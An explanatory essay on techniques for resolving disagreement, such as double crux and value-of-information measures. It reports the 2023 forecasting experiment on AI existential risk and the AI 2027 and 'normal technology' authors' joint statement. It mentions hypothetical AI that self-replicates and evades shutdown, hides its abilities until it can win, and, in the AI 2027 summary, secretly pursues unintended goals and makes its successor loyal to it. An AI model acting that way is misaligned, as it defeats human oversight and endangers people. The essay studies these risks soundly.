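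*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues), the full report on the 2023 experiment, describes a looser version. The researchers asked participants to summarize each other's views on video calls and, in a final survey, to list the best arguments on both sides. One skeptic, alias Blake, complained about the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness" as if speaking for the concerned camp. The researchers judged the summaries by comparing them with what the other camp had written. They did not ask either camp whether the other had understood its views, but some participants volunteered that the other camp had not.

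Skeptics often listed precaution among the best arguments for concern, reasoning that even an unlikely disaster deserves great care if it is bad enough. The concerned participants relied on this argument much less, since most of them didn't consider the disaster so unlikely. In a stricter test, a judge from the concerned camp might have noticed this difference and recognized that an outsider had written the list.

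Passing the test shows that a person understands a view well enough to reproduce it, but not that the view is correct or that the person has become more sympathetic to it. The test is most useful for ruling out misunderstanding as the reason a dispute continues.

### Double crux

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning techniques, developed a method called double crux. A belief B is a crux for a conclusion A if a person who gave up B would also give up A. Two people who disagree about A look for a B that is a crux for both of them and that they also disagree about. Both then accept that A is true if B is true and false if B is false. CFAR asks participants to allow that they might be wrong, assume good faith, believe that the question has a true answer, and be curious about it.

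For example, one question from the 2023 experiment concerned METR (formerly ARC Evals), an organization that assesses whether advanced AI systems could cause a catastrophe. Suppose Ana is in the concerned camp and Ben is in the skeptical camp.

1. *Find a disagreement.* Ana thinks AI poses a serious risk of existential catastrophe by 2100, and Ben doesn't.
2. *Define the terms.* They agree that "serious" means a probability of at least 5%.
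3. *Look for cruxes.* Each makes a list alone, and then they compare. Ana has written that AI systems will soon be able to survive and spread without human help. Ben has written that people will always be able to switch them off. They turn this into a question with a date. By the end of 2030, will METR or a similar group conclude that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade deactivation "in the wild"?
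4. *Imagine both answers.* Ana pictures the start of 2031 with no such finding and asks herself whether she would really go below 5%. Ben pictures the opposite and asks whether he would go above it. If Ana realizes that she would only drop from 25% to 20%, this isn't her crux.
5. *Repeat*, with a new candidate or a more specific one.

Ana's difficulty in step 4 is realistic. Her question was among the best the 2023 participants found, yet the researchers expected its answer to reduce a typical pair's disagreement by only about 5%.

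CFAR counts finding B, the crux, as progress even before anyone knows whether B is true, because the two people now agree that their disagreement depends on it. A commenter on *Double crux*, the version of the essay on the forum LessWrong, was less sure that the benefit came from the crux. It might come simply from giving people something to do other than win. CFAR's essay can't rule this out, since it offers its teachers' impressions and asks readers for anecdotes. Sabien, who wrote the essay, labels the technique "Preliminary/tentative" in *Double Crux*, a later version for CFAR's handbook. A fair trial would compare pairs who search for a crux with pairs who are only told to be curious.

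### How much a crux would teach one person

Strictly, a crux is a question whose answer would reverse a person's belief, but forecasts about catastrophe are matters of degree. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore measured how much the answer to a question would change a forecast. The value of information (VOI) is the expected improvement in a person's log score on the main question from learning the answer to the crux. A log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so scores closer to zero are better. With base-10 logarithms, someone who gave 10% to an event that happens scores −1, and someone who gave it 1% scores −2.

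Let *p* be a person's present probability of catastrophe and *c* the probability that the crux happens. Let *p₁* be the probability of catastrophe if the crux happens, and *p₀* the probability if it doesn't. Then:

KL(*q*, *p*) = *q* × log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) × log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

VOI = *c* × KL(*p₁*, *p*) + (1 − *c*) × KL(*p₀*, *p*)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average gain in log score from replacing the forecast *p* with *q* when *q* is right. VOI weights the gain from each answer by how likely the person thinks that answer is. Code in the essay *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* follows the institute's own calculator and uses base-10 logarithms. Another base would multiply every value by the same constant. The researchers chose a logarithmic measure because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%.

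They gave two examples to show how informative a participant's own best question typically was:

| | Concerned forecaster | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Present belief, *p* | 25% | 1% |
| Probability of the crux, *c* | 20% | 20% |
| Belief if yes, *p₁* | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Belief if no, *p₀* | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Average of the two | 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25.0% | 0.2 × 3.37 + 0.8 × 0.41 = 1.0% |
| Gain if yes | 0.0536 | 0.0076 |
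| Gain if no | 0.0025 | 0.0010 |
| VOI | 0.0127 | 0.0023 |
| Highest possible VOI | 0.244 | 0.0243 |
| Share of the highest possible | 5.2% | 9.5% |

A "yes" would be good news for the concerned forecaster and bad news for the skeptic. In both cases, the average of the person's possible future forecasts, weighted by their probability, equals the present forecast, as the laws of probability require. Someone who expects to revise her forecast in a particular direction should revise it now. One skeptic in the 2023 experiment noticed this problem in their own forecast. They saw about a 50% chance of revising it within seven years, almost certainly upward, so they immediately raised it tenfold.

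The same rule limits how much a confident person can expect to learn. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can expect at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%, because 10% of 1% already equals 0.1%. The researchers therefore also compare each VOI with that person's maximum possible VOI, which is the VOI of learning whether the catastrophe will happen. The skeptic's crux has less than a fifth of the VOI of the concerned forecaster's, but it would resolve a larger share of the skeptic's small uncertainty.

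VOI also separates cruxes from what the researchers call red flags. A red flag would greatly alarm a person if it happened but has a low VOI if she thinks it almost impossible.

### Whether a crux would bring two people together

Information that is valuable to both sides may still leave them as far apart as before. The value of discrimination (VOD) is the present disagreement between two people minus the disagreement they can expect after learning the answer. To measure disagreement, Rosenberg and colleagues ask what Alice would gain in log score by adopting Bob's forecast if Bob is right, and add what Bob would gain by adopting Alice's if she is right. With Alice's beliefs written as *a*, *a₁* and *a₀*, and Bob's as *b*, *b₁* and *b₀*:

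G(*a*, *b*) = KL(*b*, *a*) + KL(*a*, *b*)

VOD = G(*a*, *b*) − [*m* × G(*a₁*, *b₁*) + (1 − *m*) × G(*a₀*, *b₀*)]

Here *m* is a compromise between their two probabilities for the crux. It is the geometric mean of their odds (the square root of the two odds multiplied together), converted back to a probability. A crux is convergent if its VOD is positive and divergent if its VOD is negative, in which case resolving it would on balance push the two further apart.

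In the researchers' illustration, the crux is whether AGI will arrive:

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives | 99% | 1% |
| Catastrophe | 60% | 1% |
| Catastrophe if AGI arrives | 60% | 60% |
| Catastrophe if it doesn't | 60% | 0.4% |

Their odds on AGI are 99 to 1 and 1 to 99, so the compromise probability is 50%. Their current disagreement is 1.281. It would fall to zero if AGI arrived and rise to about 1.530 if it didn't, which averages to 0.765. The VOD is therefore about 0.52, or 40% of their current disagreement.

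Alice and Bob's extreme disagreement about AGI is what makes this possible. The reason is easiest to see if disagreement is just the difference between two probabilities. Suppose both people give the crux the same probability, *c*. Each person's present belief is the average of his or her possible future beliefs:

*a* = *c* × *a₁* + (1 − *c*) × *a₀*

*b* = *c* × *b₁* + (1 − *c*) × *b₀*

Subtracting one line from the other gives:

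*a* − *b* = *c* × (*a₁* − *b₁*) + (1 − *c*) × (*a₀* − *b₀*)

If Alice's estimate stays above Bob's whatever the answer, the right-hand side is the gap they should expect afterward, and it equals the gap they have now. If their order flips under one of the answers, that difference becomes negative and partly cancels the other in the sum. But a gap is always positive, so the expected gap is then larger than the present one. When both sides give a crux the same probability, the gap they should expect after resolving it is therefore never smaller than the one they have now.

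The two forecasters from the VOI table illustrate this, if we suppose that their cruxes are the same event. They start 24 points apart. A "yes" would narrow the gap to 2.83 points, while a "no" would widen it to 29.29. With these outcomes weighted at 20% and 80%, the expected gap is still 24 points. On the logarithmic measure, it grows from 0.36 to 0.47, so the question would count as a divergent crux even though both forecasters would learn a good deal from the answer.

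This supports CFAR's requirement that the two people disagree about B. In another of the institute's examples, one person gives AI-caused extinction a 1% chance and the other gives it 40%. Both think extinction is very likely if AI transforms economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise, but the first gives that transformation a 1% chance and the second gives it 44%. The growth question's VOD is 99.3% of the maximum because nearly all of their disagreement is about whether the transformation will happen.

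Even then, Alice and Bob may not both expect to converge. Alice is almost sure that AGI will arrive and that Bob will come up to her 60%. Bob is almost sure that it won't, which would leave them 59.6 points apart. By his probabilities, the expected gap is 59 points, the same as it is now. The convergence comes from assuming a 50% chance that AGI arrives, a compromise that neither of them believes.

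### Where the search fails

Some pairs have no crux in common. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* attributes many such cases to differences in people's basic concepts. One person may explain every government response to a crisis by a single idea, such as institutional competence, while another judges each response separately. Two questions that seem redundant to the first person may both be critical to the second. The essay suggests that each person make forecasts using the other's set of questions, and that they then discuss where their forecasts differ. CFAR advises that if only one person has clear cruxes, the pair can work on those.

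Some people can't identify their own cruxes, and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) admits that it hasn't worked out how to teach this reliably. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried structured interviews. They asked 24 people, nearly all experts on AI or existential risk, to name an event that was at least 10% likely by a given date and would greatly change their estimate of the risk of AI-caused extinction. They then asked what could matter next if that event had happened. Eight superforecasters rated the resulting questions. On average, the questions resolving by 2030 had nine times the standardized value of information (VOI) of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. But the process was laborious, and the raters were few and mostly skeptical.

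A promising question can fail because its terms are vague. One question in the 2023 experiment asked whether AI models would demonstrate "convergent instrumental subgoals", which are aims, such as gaining resources, that would help with almost any other aim. A concerned participant called the resulting forecast "essentially meaningless" because it depended entirely on who judged the demonstrations. The METR question had detailed criteria, but a skeptic still objected that the answer might be "Yes, but only barely".

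People can also interpret a vague question according to what they already expect. If a question asks whether an AI will resist being shut down, a person who fears AI may imagine it defying a powerful government, while a skeptic imagines a case that counts only on a technicality. Their answers may then differ because they are picturing different events, even if they seem to be interpreting the same evidence differently. Having a panel of judges decide the answer helps only if both sides trust the panel. For a question about whether researchers had found a solution to alignment in principle, the concerned team was to choose the panel, which gave skeptics an obvious reason to discount a "yes".

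Finally, a belief may rest on many minor reasons. CFAR describes a person with eight reasons, any five of which would be enough. She could lose three and keep her conclusion, so no single reason is a crux by itself, and an opponent who refutes one will wonder why she doesn't change her mind. Adding up the VOI of separate questions doesn't solve this, because their answers may overlap or may matter only in combination. McCaslin and colleagues therefore asked forecasters about combinations of answers to four questions at a time. The number of possible combinations doubles with each added yes-or-no question, from 16 for four questions to 1,024 for ten.

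## The 2023 experiment with forecasters and AI experts

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its adversarial collaboration on AI risk from April 1 to May 31, 2023. GPT-4 had just come out, and regulators and the public were only beginning to respond to it, so the forecasts below reflect what participants believed that spring. The institute released the full report in March 2024. A peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

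### The tournament that prompted it

From June to October 2022, the institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Superforecasters and experts in particular dangers estimated the main risks to humanity, worked together, and had incentives to share persuasive arguments. Experts gave higher estimates than superforecasters for every possible cause of extinction, including nuclear weapons and biological threats, but the difference was much larger for AI:

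| Median forecast for 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

Neither group persuaded the other much. They often agreed about the next few years of AI and still disagreed about extinction.

Some readers blamed the tournament for the continued disagreement. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments that AI could cause extinction, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while also working on a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. He admitted that he was unprepared to explain his own view because he had mostly forgotten that smart people might think AI was hype. Another participant, Damien Laird, saw comments and messages within the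 teams decline. These complaints led to the testable prediction that better advocates with more time would bring the two sides closer together.

### Eight weeks of argument

Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 skeptics from the tournament, nine superforecasters and two domain experts. All had put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1% and had explained their forecasts well. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and the organizers expected them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended the first candidates, and the organizers then searched more widely.

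All participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Existential catastrophes included extinction and any collapse in which the world's population stayed below one million, or its annual output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

The skeptics prepared by reading a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this might be the most important century in history. Most of them also questioned specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. The two groups argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with an opponent. Moderators led about 35 of these calls and intervened on the forum when an exchange turned combative. The median skeptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

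Participants and organizers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organizers turned the most promising into 33 questions for forecasts of about ten minutes each, and chose four for forecasts that took about an hour. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The organizers then calculated what each person's forecast of catastrophe would have to be if the event didn't happen.

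### How far the forecasts moved

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The medians moved slightly closer together, but argument accounts for little of the change. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six said this was because governments, the public or leading figures in AI were responding to the danger better than they had expected, or because they had not previously allowed for regulation.

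These three people account for 38 of the 55 percentage points by which the concerned group's forecasts fell in total. One of them lowered their forecast from 25% to 20% and was the group's median both times, so the headline change is that person's revision. Another cut theirs from 60% to 30%. A further ten points came from someone who now thought AI might take over without soon causing extinction, which brought that person only a little closer to the skeptics' view.

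Five skeptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. One of the five who raised their forecasts did so after realizing that a collapse before 2100 would count even if the last people died later. Another skeptic became more worried after discussing why an AI with almost any goal might seek power, but ended with a lower forecast than they started with because they expected regulation to slow open-source AI.

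So little movement is not unusual in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in them whether they or their opponents had shifted their beliefs. About 34% described a shift, 24% described none, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. The selection of participants also made convergence less likely in the AI experiment, because its skeptics were people whose forecasts had stayed low through a whole tournament of debate.

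### Whether the groups understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues examined four possible sources of the disagreement: poor engagement, different expectations for the years to 2030, different expectations for the longer term, and differences in worldview beyond AI.

The researchers found little sign that poor engagement explained the groups' disagreement. Participants spent far longer on AI than they could have in the tournament, and each group could list the other's main arguments. Seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied with the concerned group, and six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied with the skeptics. One skeptic and three concerned participants were dissatisfied.

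The first argument on the concerned group's own list was that survival requires many things to go right. A reader of the summary that the Forecasting Research Institute posted on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that the skeptics' list of the best arguments for concern left it out. The omission may matter, because one concerned participant wrote that many in that camp reasoned this way. The skeptics could repeat the claims about alignment and rapid progress, but they may not have seen how their opponents combined them.

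The report's executive summary calls the evidence against misunderstanding "moderate", while its conclusion calls it "strong". "Moderate" is the better word because the experiment makes it unlikely that the skeptics hadn't heard the case, but cannot rule out a deeper failure to understand it.

### What could change their minds by 2030

The camps mostly didn't expect to agree about the risk even once they knew what the next few years brought, which suggests that their disagreement wasn't mainly about those years. Learning the answer to the best question the participants found would remove only about 5% of a typical pair's disagreement.

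The METR question from the double-crux example, about whether AI models can replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, was the strongest convergent crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. The next best question was the strongest for only seven pairs.

The pair with the median result were a skeptic with the alias Blake and a concerned participant with the alias Yael:

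| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an evaluator finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of existential catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if an evaluator finds them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if no evaluator does | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

If 22% is used as a compromise between their two probabilities of a finding, the expected gap is about 21.7 percentage points, one point narrower than in 2023. On the logarithmic measure behind the value of discrimination, the reduction is 5.35%. Under Yael's own probabilities, however, the gap would stay the same on average.

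If an evaluator found these abilities, the gap between Blake and Yael would grow, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. Most of the expected convergence comes from the more likely case, in which nobody finds the abilities by 2030 and Yael becomes slightly less worried. The median skeptic would react more strongly than Blake to a finding, raising their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but gave such a finding only a 1% chance.

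Other participants expected much larger changes. Kim, a skeptic, would raise an estimate of 0.02% to 5%, fearing a self-copying AI that worked in secret toward a hidden goal. Ume, from the concerned group, would drop from 60% to 3%, reasoning that a dangerous system would have reason to hide such abilities until it was strong enough to win, so a system that displayed them would probably be aligned.

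The wording is also ambiguous. A reader on the forum LessWrong, where the Forecasting Research Institute also posted its summary, asked what avoiding shutdown would require. It could mean renting space from several cloud companies and restarting any deleted copy, or it could mean breaking into secured private computing clusters, which the reader thought would take a team of human engineers. An evaluator could reasonably report the first ability years before the second.

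Most of the other strong questions mattered to only one group. The concerned group's median forecast was 25%. It would rise to 40% if major powers went to war and fall to 2% if alignment were solved in principle, but solving alignment would not change the median skeptic's forecast. Skeptics cared more about whether technology capable of killing everyone was coming, and whether AI had swung an election without anyone directing it to.

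Some popular topics of debate were useless as cruxes. The median member of each group would learn nothing about the risk from knowing whether the US economy would grow by an average of 4% a year until 2030, whether AI would become a partisan issue, or whether the government would require tests before companies release AI systems. But the forecasters spent only ten minutes on each of these questions, and more precise ones about growth or regulation might have been more useful.

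For each group, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Skeptics wanted to know whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more. Concerned participants wanted to know whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. The median skeptic would not change their own estimate at all based on what those researchers did. On balance, the answer to the question about alignment researchers would widen the gap between a typical pair by about 10%, more than the answer to any other question.

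Rosenberg and colleagues suggest a more charitable explanation for this than tribal loyalty. A superforecaster who trusts other superforecasters' judgment can assume that something important happened if they all became alarmed, but has no reason to assume this about people whose reasoning already seems flawed. Gus, a skeptic, said that if the alignment researchers' arguments did not convince him in 2023, he saw no reason to follow them merely because they had changed their minds.

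The organizers acknowledge that they may have missed the best questions. A simpler explanation for the weak results is that people can learn only a limited amount from seven years of evidence about the following seventy years.

### Agreement over a longer period

The two groups agreed more about the longer term. Both expected this century to bring powerful AI, defined in the survey as AI that outperforms people at the cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The median skeptic gave this a 90% chance by 2100 and the median concerned participant 88%, so the groups were not divided over whether AI would become powerful.

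The two groups disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force in events was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. Three skeptics answered "never". Skeptics argued that the last few percent of tasks might remain hard to automate for a long time, as driving has, and that an AI would need robots as well as intelligence to gain power over the physical world. They also gave a 20.4% chance that people would develop powerful AI but not deploy it widely, because of its cost or a collective decision. The concerned group's median was 4%.

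The gap between the forecast displacement dates of 2045 and 2450 is less informative than it looks, partly because "displaced" is ambiguous. A LessWrong reader asked whether humans would count as displaced if they followed AI advisers who truly served their interests, or if they gradually turned themselves into artificial minds. Some participants also did not regard displacement as a bad outcome, so a person who forecast an early date may have been hopeful or afraid.

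The two groups expected different timescales partly because they disagreed about whether AI would speed up its own development. Kim, a skeptic, pointed out that technologies often help to produce more of themselves without causing explosive growth. Trucks carry truck parts, and computer chips help engineers design better chips. Kim also doubted that AI companies were short of researchers, because Google could afford many more and chose not to hire them. Xander, from the concerned group, replied that good researchers are scarce and take years to train, whereas an AI researcher could be copied cheaply and would soon improve itself. Dean, another skeptic, answered that the data centers to run the copies would still take time and money to build.

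The groups came closest on severe harm of any kind. The survey combined extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in human well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale, whether AI itself or people misusing it were responsible. (The median country scored about 5.7 at the time.)

| Period | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
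| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

(Medians of separate questions need not add up, which is why the skeptics' first three figures come to more than 30%.)

The totals of 30% and 40% are similar partly because they combine different fears. The median forecast for AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100 was 12% in the concerned group and 0.02% among the skeptics. The skeptics were slightly more worried about people using AI to make life miserable, for example through a global surveillance state, at 4% compared with 2%. They also placed most of the danger after 2100, when nobody now making policy will be alive. No one will be able to check a forecast for the year 3023 in time to inform this debate.

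Still, many of the skeptics considered their own forecasts worryingly high. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", Gus wrote. Blake thought that governments should respond in the same way to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance, because both were far too high. On this view, people who gave those two forecasts could support the same precautions.

The groups also disagreed about catastrophes that would leave survivors. The LessWrong reader, whose forecasts were close to the concerned group's, considered extinction perhaps five times less likely than other extremely bad outcomes from AI, and thought the focus on it could mislead. The organizers also asked about a less extreme event, in which AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years before 2100. The median forecast was 32% in the concerned group and 1% in the skeptical group. The ratio between the groups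 was much smaller than for existential catastrophe, but they were still far apart.

Even if the participants had agreed on a forecast, they would still have disagreed about what it meant. One of the four longer questions asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. The concerned group's median forecast was 43% and the skeptical group's was 2%, and the two groups' ranges did not overlap. But ten participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make catastrophe less likely, and four saw no effect. Within the concerned group, Vincent took such growth as a sign of AI powerful enough to be dangerous, while Stella took it as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI, since the question excluded output from AI outside human control.

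### Different starting points

Many of the arguments were about how to reason about unprecedented events. Skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that people respond to threats. They distrusted long theoretical arguments, and Blake listed earlier alarms that had come to little, including the population bomb and the Y2K computer bug. Concerned participants reasoned from what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. They thought that a species that meets a more intelligent one is in grave danger, and that history before that meeting is a poor guide to what follows.

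Teshi, from the concerned group, described the difference as "default-success" versus "default-failure". Skeptics multiply the probabilities of the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants multiply the probabilities of the things that must go right for it to survive. With five independent conditions that each have a 50% chance, the probability of catastrophe is about 3% if catastrophe requires all five, but about 97% if survival requires all five. Two people could therefore agree on the probability of every condition and still reach opposite conclusions, depending on which outcome they treat as the default.

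This is the most useful idea in the report, although it describes how people argued and is not a measured result. It also explains why both sides could accept that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Skeptics find it extraordinary to claim that a species hundreds of thousands of years old will die out this century, while concerned participants find it extraordinary to claim that humans will keep living safely alongside machines smarter than they are.

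Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum disputed whether this was a difference in worldview. One suggested that the concerned participants might trust long arguments only when the subject was AI, which would make their reasoning special pleading. Another thought the burden of proof explained the pattern, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain how it will happen, while someone who predicts continuity can point to the record. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right. A few of its questions were about other subjects, such as a war between major powers, but the organizers left open whether the two groups would also differ over long theoretical arguments in other debates. A similar study of another long-term danger could help settle that.

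One reader made the sharper criticism that the concerned group had failed a fair test. If a complicated argument doesn't persuade people with excellent forecasting records, the reader argued, it is probably not good enough to overcome the general unreliability of complicated arguments. The reader added that AI safety researchers had more reason to be biased, since being right would make them some of the most important people in history, while the superforecasters had little to lose by raising their estimates to 2% or 3%.

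For a reader with no other information, the superforecasters' resistance is evidence against a forecast of 20%. But the organizers chose these superforecasters because they were skeptical, so their continued skepticism is weaker evidence than it would be from a random sample. Their track records also come from a different kind of question. In one large forecasting project, questions stayed open for an average of 214 days. Skill at predicting elections or wars over a few months may carry over to predicting the fate of humanity over 77 years, but nobody has shown that it does.

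### How reliable the forecasts are

With 11 people in each group, a few different recruits could have changed the ranking of cruxes. To see how much, the organizers repeatedly drew groups of 11 from the real participants, allowing repeats. Among the concerned, the questions about rapid growth and about alignment researchers nearly always stayed near the top. Among the skeptics, the question about superforecasters ranked above each of the others in about three-quarters of the samples, but the order of many lower-ranked questions was mostly due to chance.

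The concerned group was recruited through the effective altruism community and Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, which also limits what the group can represent. Open Philanthropy considered the members good advocates of the case for concern. The experiment had no separate group for critics focused on AI's present harms or for accelerationists, although both are part of the wider debate. Open Philanthropy also had a role in settling the questions. A panel of its researchers would judge whether AI had caused a catastrophe, and a similar panel would decide whether another evaluator's aims were close enough to METR's to count.

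The conditional forecasts are probably the weakest part of the data. One question was about two disasters caused by AI within three years, the second larger than the first. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant put the risk of existential catastrophe at 37% if both occurred. After about an hour's thought, the median was 17%, so the disasters had gone from a sign of much higher risk to a sign of slightly lower risk. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%.

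People may also be bad at predicting what would change their minds. Concerned participants often expected new policies to make little difference to their forecasts, but during those same two months, some of them cut their forecasts substantially because policymakers had begun to pay attention.

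## How two opposed groups wrote a joint statement

The forecasters of 2023 disagreed less about the years to 2030 than about the decades after them. Two groups of writers later found the same pattern in their own views, and in November 2025 Asterisk published eleven points on which they agreed. One group had written a scenario in which AI escapes human control within a few years, and the other had written the best-known argument that this will not happen.

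### The two theses

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander published *AI 2027* in April 2025. They predicted that superhuman AI would change the world more in the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did, and illustrated this with a month-by-month story about a fictional American company called OpenBrain.

The story turns on automated AI research, the use of AI to do the work of improving AI. OpenBrain builds models that program well and uses them to develop better models, which speed up the research again:

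| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best system | Speed of progress in AI methods, compared with people working without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, a useful but scatterbrained assistant | 1.5 times |
| January 2027 | Agent-2, nearly as good an engineer as the top experts | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, better than any human programmer | 4 times |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, in hundreds of thousands of copies | 10 times |
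| September 2027 | Agent-4, better than any human at AI research | 50 times |

OpenBrain makes a year's progress in methods every week at 50 times the normal speed, and it has superintelligence by December. Kokotajlo explained one source of such figures in a debate with Arvind Narayanan, Bankless' *Runaway Superintelligence or Normal Technology?* (2025). His group asked researchers at AI companies how much slower their work would go with less computing power. A staff of AIs that think 30 times as fast as people is like a company that does everything 30 times as fast but has a thirtieth of the computing power, so the shortage cancels part of the gain.

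The danger in the story comes from training. OpenBrain can check whether its models are honest about programming and similar subjects, but elsewhere it can't tell honest answers from ones that only look honest. Agent-4 ends up with goals its makers never intended and secretly tries to make its successor loyal to itself. The public first hears of Agent-4 when a whistleblower leaks a memo. In one ending OpenBrain slows down and people keep control, and in the other it keeps racing and almost everyone dies. The authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, though their median dates were somewhat later.

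Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* two weeks later, by coincidence. They meant the title as a description of today's AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. That September, they restated their core argument in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025). They argued that AI does good or harm only once people deploy it, so its slow path from the laboratory to the economy gives society many chances to intervene. Most limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, in laws, habits and the need to learn from the real world, so an AI couldn't remove them by improving its own design. As one example of slow adoption, they noted that almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users tried them on any given day.

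Narayanan added an argument about superintelligence in the debate with Kokotajlo. He said computers far surpass people at chess because human players are limited by how fast they can calculate, but faster calculation doesn't lift the limits on writers, such as what anyone knows about the world and how persuasive a text can be. He and Kapoor also think people can control AI without aligning it. They compare the problem to phishing, where email filters and secure browsers protect people better than limits on what anyone can write.

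Alexander answered for the other side in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He argued that cautious hospitals don't determine the pace, because the adopters who matter most in *AI 2027* are AI companies, governments and armies. He called self-improvement the "key point of disagreement" and was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor had treated it as a minor issue.

### Why a middle ground is hard to find

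Many readers wanted a position halfway between the two. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their September guide that such a position is surprisingly hard to construct. Each view is coherent and has its own account of how technology changes society, so combining parts of both risks an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". For example, someone who believes that organizations need decades to absorb AI, but also that superintelligence will transform the economy by 2030, has to explain why the barriers that slowed every earlier technology won't slow AI. That explanation will probably be the one in *AI 2027*. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that if their own view is wrong, it is more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong.

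Narayanan and Kapoor also described how the two sides talk past each other. Kokotajlo's group kept asking them what the world would look like in 2035 or 2045 and treated the lack of an answer as a defect. Narayanan and Kapoor think such scenarios make sense only within the other group's worldview, because in their own, the future depends heavily on what people and institutions choose to do.

Another misunderstanding was about Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander objected that there is no reason to think evolution on the African savanna gave humans the best possible forecasting ability. But Narayanan and Kapoor meant people equipped with polls, software and AI itself, so his point about human biology did not address their claim.

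Their case against a middle ground is weaker than it looks. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they note that their argument about the economy barely overlaps with their argument about safety, and that a reader can coherently accept one without the other. The journalist Derek Thompson did so in 2026. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, he agrees that AI is changing the labor market slowly but thinks its dangers justify extraordinary government action. His position is a consistent middle ground. It is much harder to find a middle position on whether self-improving AI could overcome external limits.

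Two groups can write a joint statement without finding a middle ground, as long as it contains only claims that people holding either view can accept. In the same guide, Narayanan and Kapoor announced that they were working on a list of such claims with the *AI 2027* authors.

### From a failed search to a shared text

The essay grew out of a closed-door workshop on automated AI research, which the Center for Security and Emerging Technology held over a day and a half in July 2025. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants easily talked past each other because they pictured the process differently. Kapoor and Larsen attended with Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who studies the security of AI systems. They tried to find points about the near future on which they strongly disagreed but, to everyone's surprise, could not.

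A hint of this had come a month earlier on Bankless, when Narayanan said that the world of 2027 would look more or less like the world of 2025 and Kokotajlo replied that he thought so too. In *AI 2027*, the economy barely changes during 2027 because the acceleration happens inside one company, and the factories and new industries come in 2028. Although the two theories are opposed, an ordinary observer would see much the same thing under either for a couple of years.

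The search turned up no strong near-term disagreement, which was good news for anyone who wanted the groups to cooperate. But it also turned up no obvious near-term test that could help settle the argument. By the arithmetic of convergent cruxes, two people who give an event the same probability can't expect its outcome to shrink the gap between them.

Carlini wrote the first draft, drawing on conversations with the others at the workshop, at a conference called the Curve, and elsewhere. The others then revised it a few times until they were satisfied that it represented their views. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen spoke for *AI 2027*. Its other two authors, Dean and Alexander, did not sign.

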